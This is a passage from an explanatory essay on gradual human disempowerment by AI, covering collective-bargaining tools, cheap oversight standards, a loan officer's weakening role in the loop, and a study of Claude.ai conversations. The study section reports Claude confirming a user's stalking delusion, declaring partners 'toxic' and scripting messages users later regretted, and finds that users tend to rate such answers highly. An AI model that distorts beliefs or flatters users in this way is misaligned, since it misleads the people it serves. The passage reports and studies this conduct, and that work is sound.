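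A developer could also build tools that help people make decisions together, which could give them more power without making their work more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better forecasting, software for collective bargaining, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. For example, the tenants of 400 flats with the same landlord could each tell an AI delegate what rent and repairs they would accept. The delegates might agree in an afternoon on a joint offer that would have taken the tenants months of meetings.

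A developer's intent may matter most here, because a company could build such tools without having to stop anyone else from automating work. Duvenaud wants these improvements in place before people lose their influence. But who gets the tools matters as much as what they do, because the landlord could use similar software to negotiate with each of the 400 tenants separately.

Norms and standards could spread beyond one company's customers. Kulveit and colleagues want AI's work in areas such as law and science to remain understandable to people, and they discuss rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions. They see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a company loses by following a rule, the more it gains by getting around it. Countries that reject the rule may also gain an advantage. A cheap standard should therefore last longer. If a standard costs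 1% of revenue to follow, a rival gains little by ignoring it, but if it costs 30%, the rival can undercut every company that complies. A developer that found a cheap way to keep AI's reasoning readable might have more effect than one that gave up a large part of its business.

### A loan officer in the loop

Oversight rules often keep a person in the loop, which means that an AI's recommendation takes effect only after somebody approves it. That person may or may not influence the outcome. Suppose a loan officer works at a bank where an AI system recommends whether to accept each application. She receives 60 applications in an eight-hour day, and checking one properly, by reading the accounts and phoning the applicant, takes her 40 minutes. She can check 12, or 20%, if she approves the rest without looking. If the bank starts sending her 300 a day, she can check 4%.

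Her role gives her power only if she knows enough to disagree and is able to refuse. To disagree, she needs the applicant's records, the system's reasons, and enough experience to spot a mistake. If every refusal means an hour of paperwork and a smaller bonus, she will probably learn to agree.

Finally, she must be able to change how the system decides. Suppose it keeps rejecting fishing crews because they earn nothing in winter, although they have always repaid their loans. If she can only overturn individual rejections, the system will reject the next crew for the same reason.

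The bank could measure her influence by counting the outcomes she changes. If she overturns four recommendations in 100 and her manager reverses three of those decisions, she changes one outcome in 100. A low number doesn't prove she is powerless, since the system may usually be right. To check, the bank could give her recommendations with deliberate mistakes and count how many she catches and how often her decision stands.

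Her position may weaken even if it starts out strong. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automating a decision keeps getting cheaper, while checking it is still limited by human time. If banks stop hiring juniors, fewer people will learn the work well enough to replace her. The bank can also use her corrections to train the system, making her less necessary. Using a second AI to check the first may not help much, because both may miss the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues therefore call the human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable, though they think investing in training people and in better checking tools could preserve human control.

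At some point, the bank might employ her only because the law requires a human signature. Her influence would then depend on politicians, whom the bank can lobby. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of interaction between the economy and the state.

Giving the loan officer more control wouldn't necessarily give applicants more control. American loan officers have used their discretion to turn away Black applicants. Applicants would need their own ways to see the reasons for a decision, appeal it and get a bad rule changed.

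### When assistance replaces judgement

People can also hand over their judgement when nobody pushes them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

One AI model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that Claude might distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over actions that should express the user's values. In a test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The examples in this table are typical of the patterns in the study, and the rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

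| Risk | Example | Conversations with a severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that government agents are stalking the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Replaced moral judgements | Claude declares a partner "toxic", and the user accepts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that don't express the user's values | Claude scripts a user's romantic messages, and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

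These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 75,000 in the first row alone. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

The ratings measure the potential for harm, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In about 1 in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

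The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk higher than average. Ratings fell below average when conversations showed signs that users had acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to approve. Risky conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

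Much of this would look like augmentation in Anthropic's usage data. A user who asks "am I wrong?" about a quarrel wants Claude to check a judgement, and one who redrafts a message with Claude ten times is iterating. Both stay involved, but Claude may supply the judgement that matters. Claude gave users the verdicts and scripts they asked for, and Anthropic notes that these users weren't passive victims of manipulation. Letting AI take over a skill isn't always a loss of this kind, though. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when a sailor relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars, because the sailor still chooses where to go.

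Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment through the workplace. They expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want even while the people in the teams still have jobs. The study gives only weak evidence that this is happening, because it covers consumer accounts and found moderate or severe risk in only about 1.2% of conversations about business and finance.

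A developer that wanted to protect its users' judgement would have to change how it trains its models. Training often uses a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random, so training for those three qualities had done little to discourage such answers.

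The researchers have published their prompts and rating scales, so other developers could run the same checks. Acting on the results might be harder, because a company would sometimes have to give users answers they liked less at the time, while its rivals could keep telling them what they wanted to hear.
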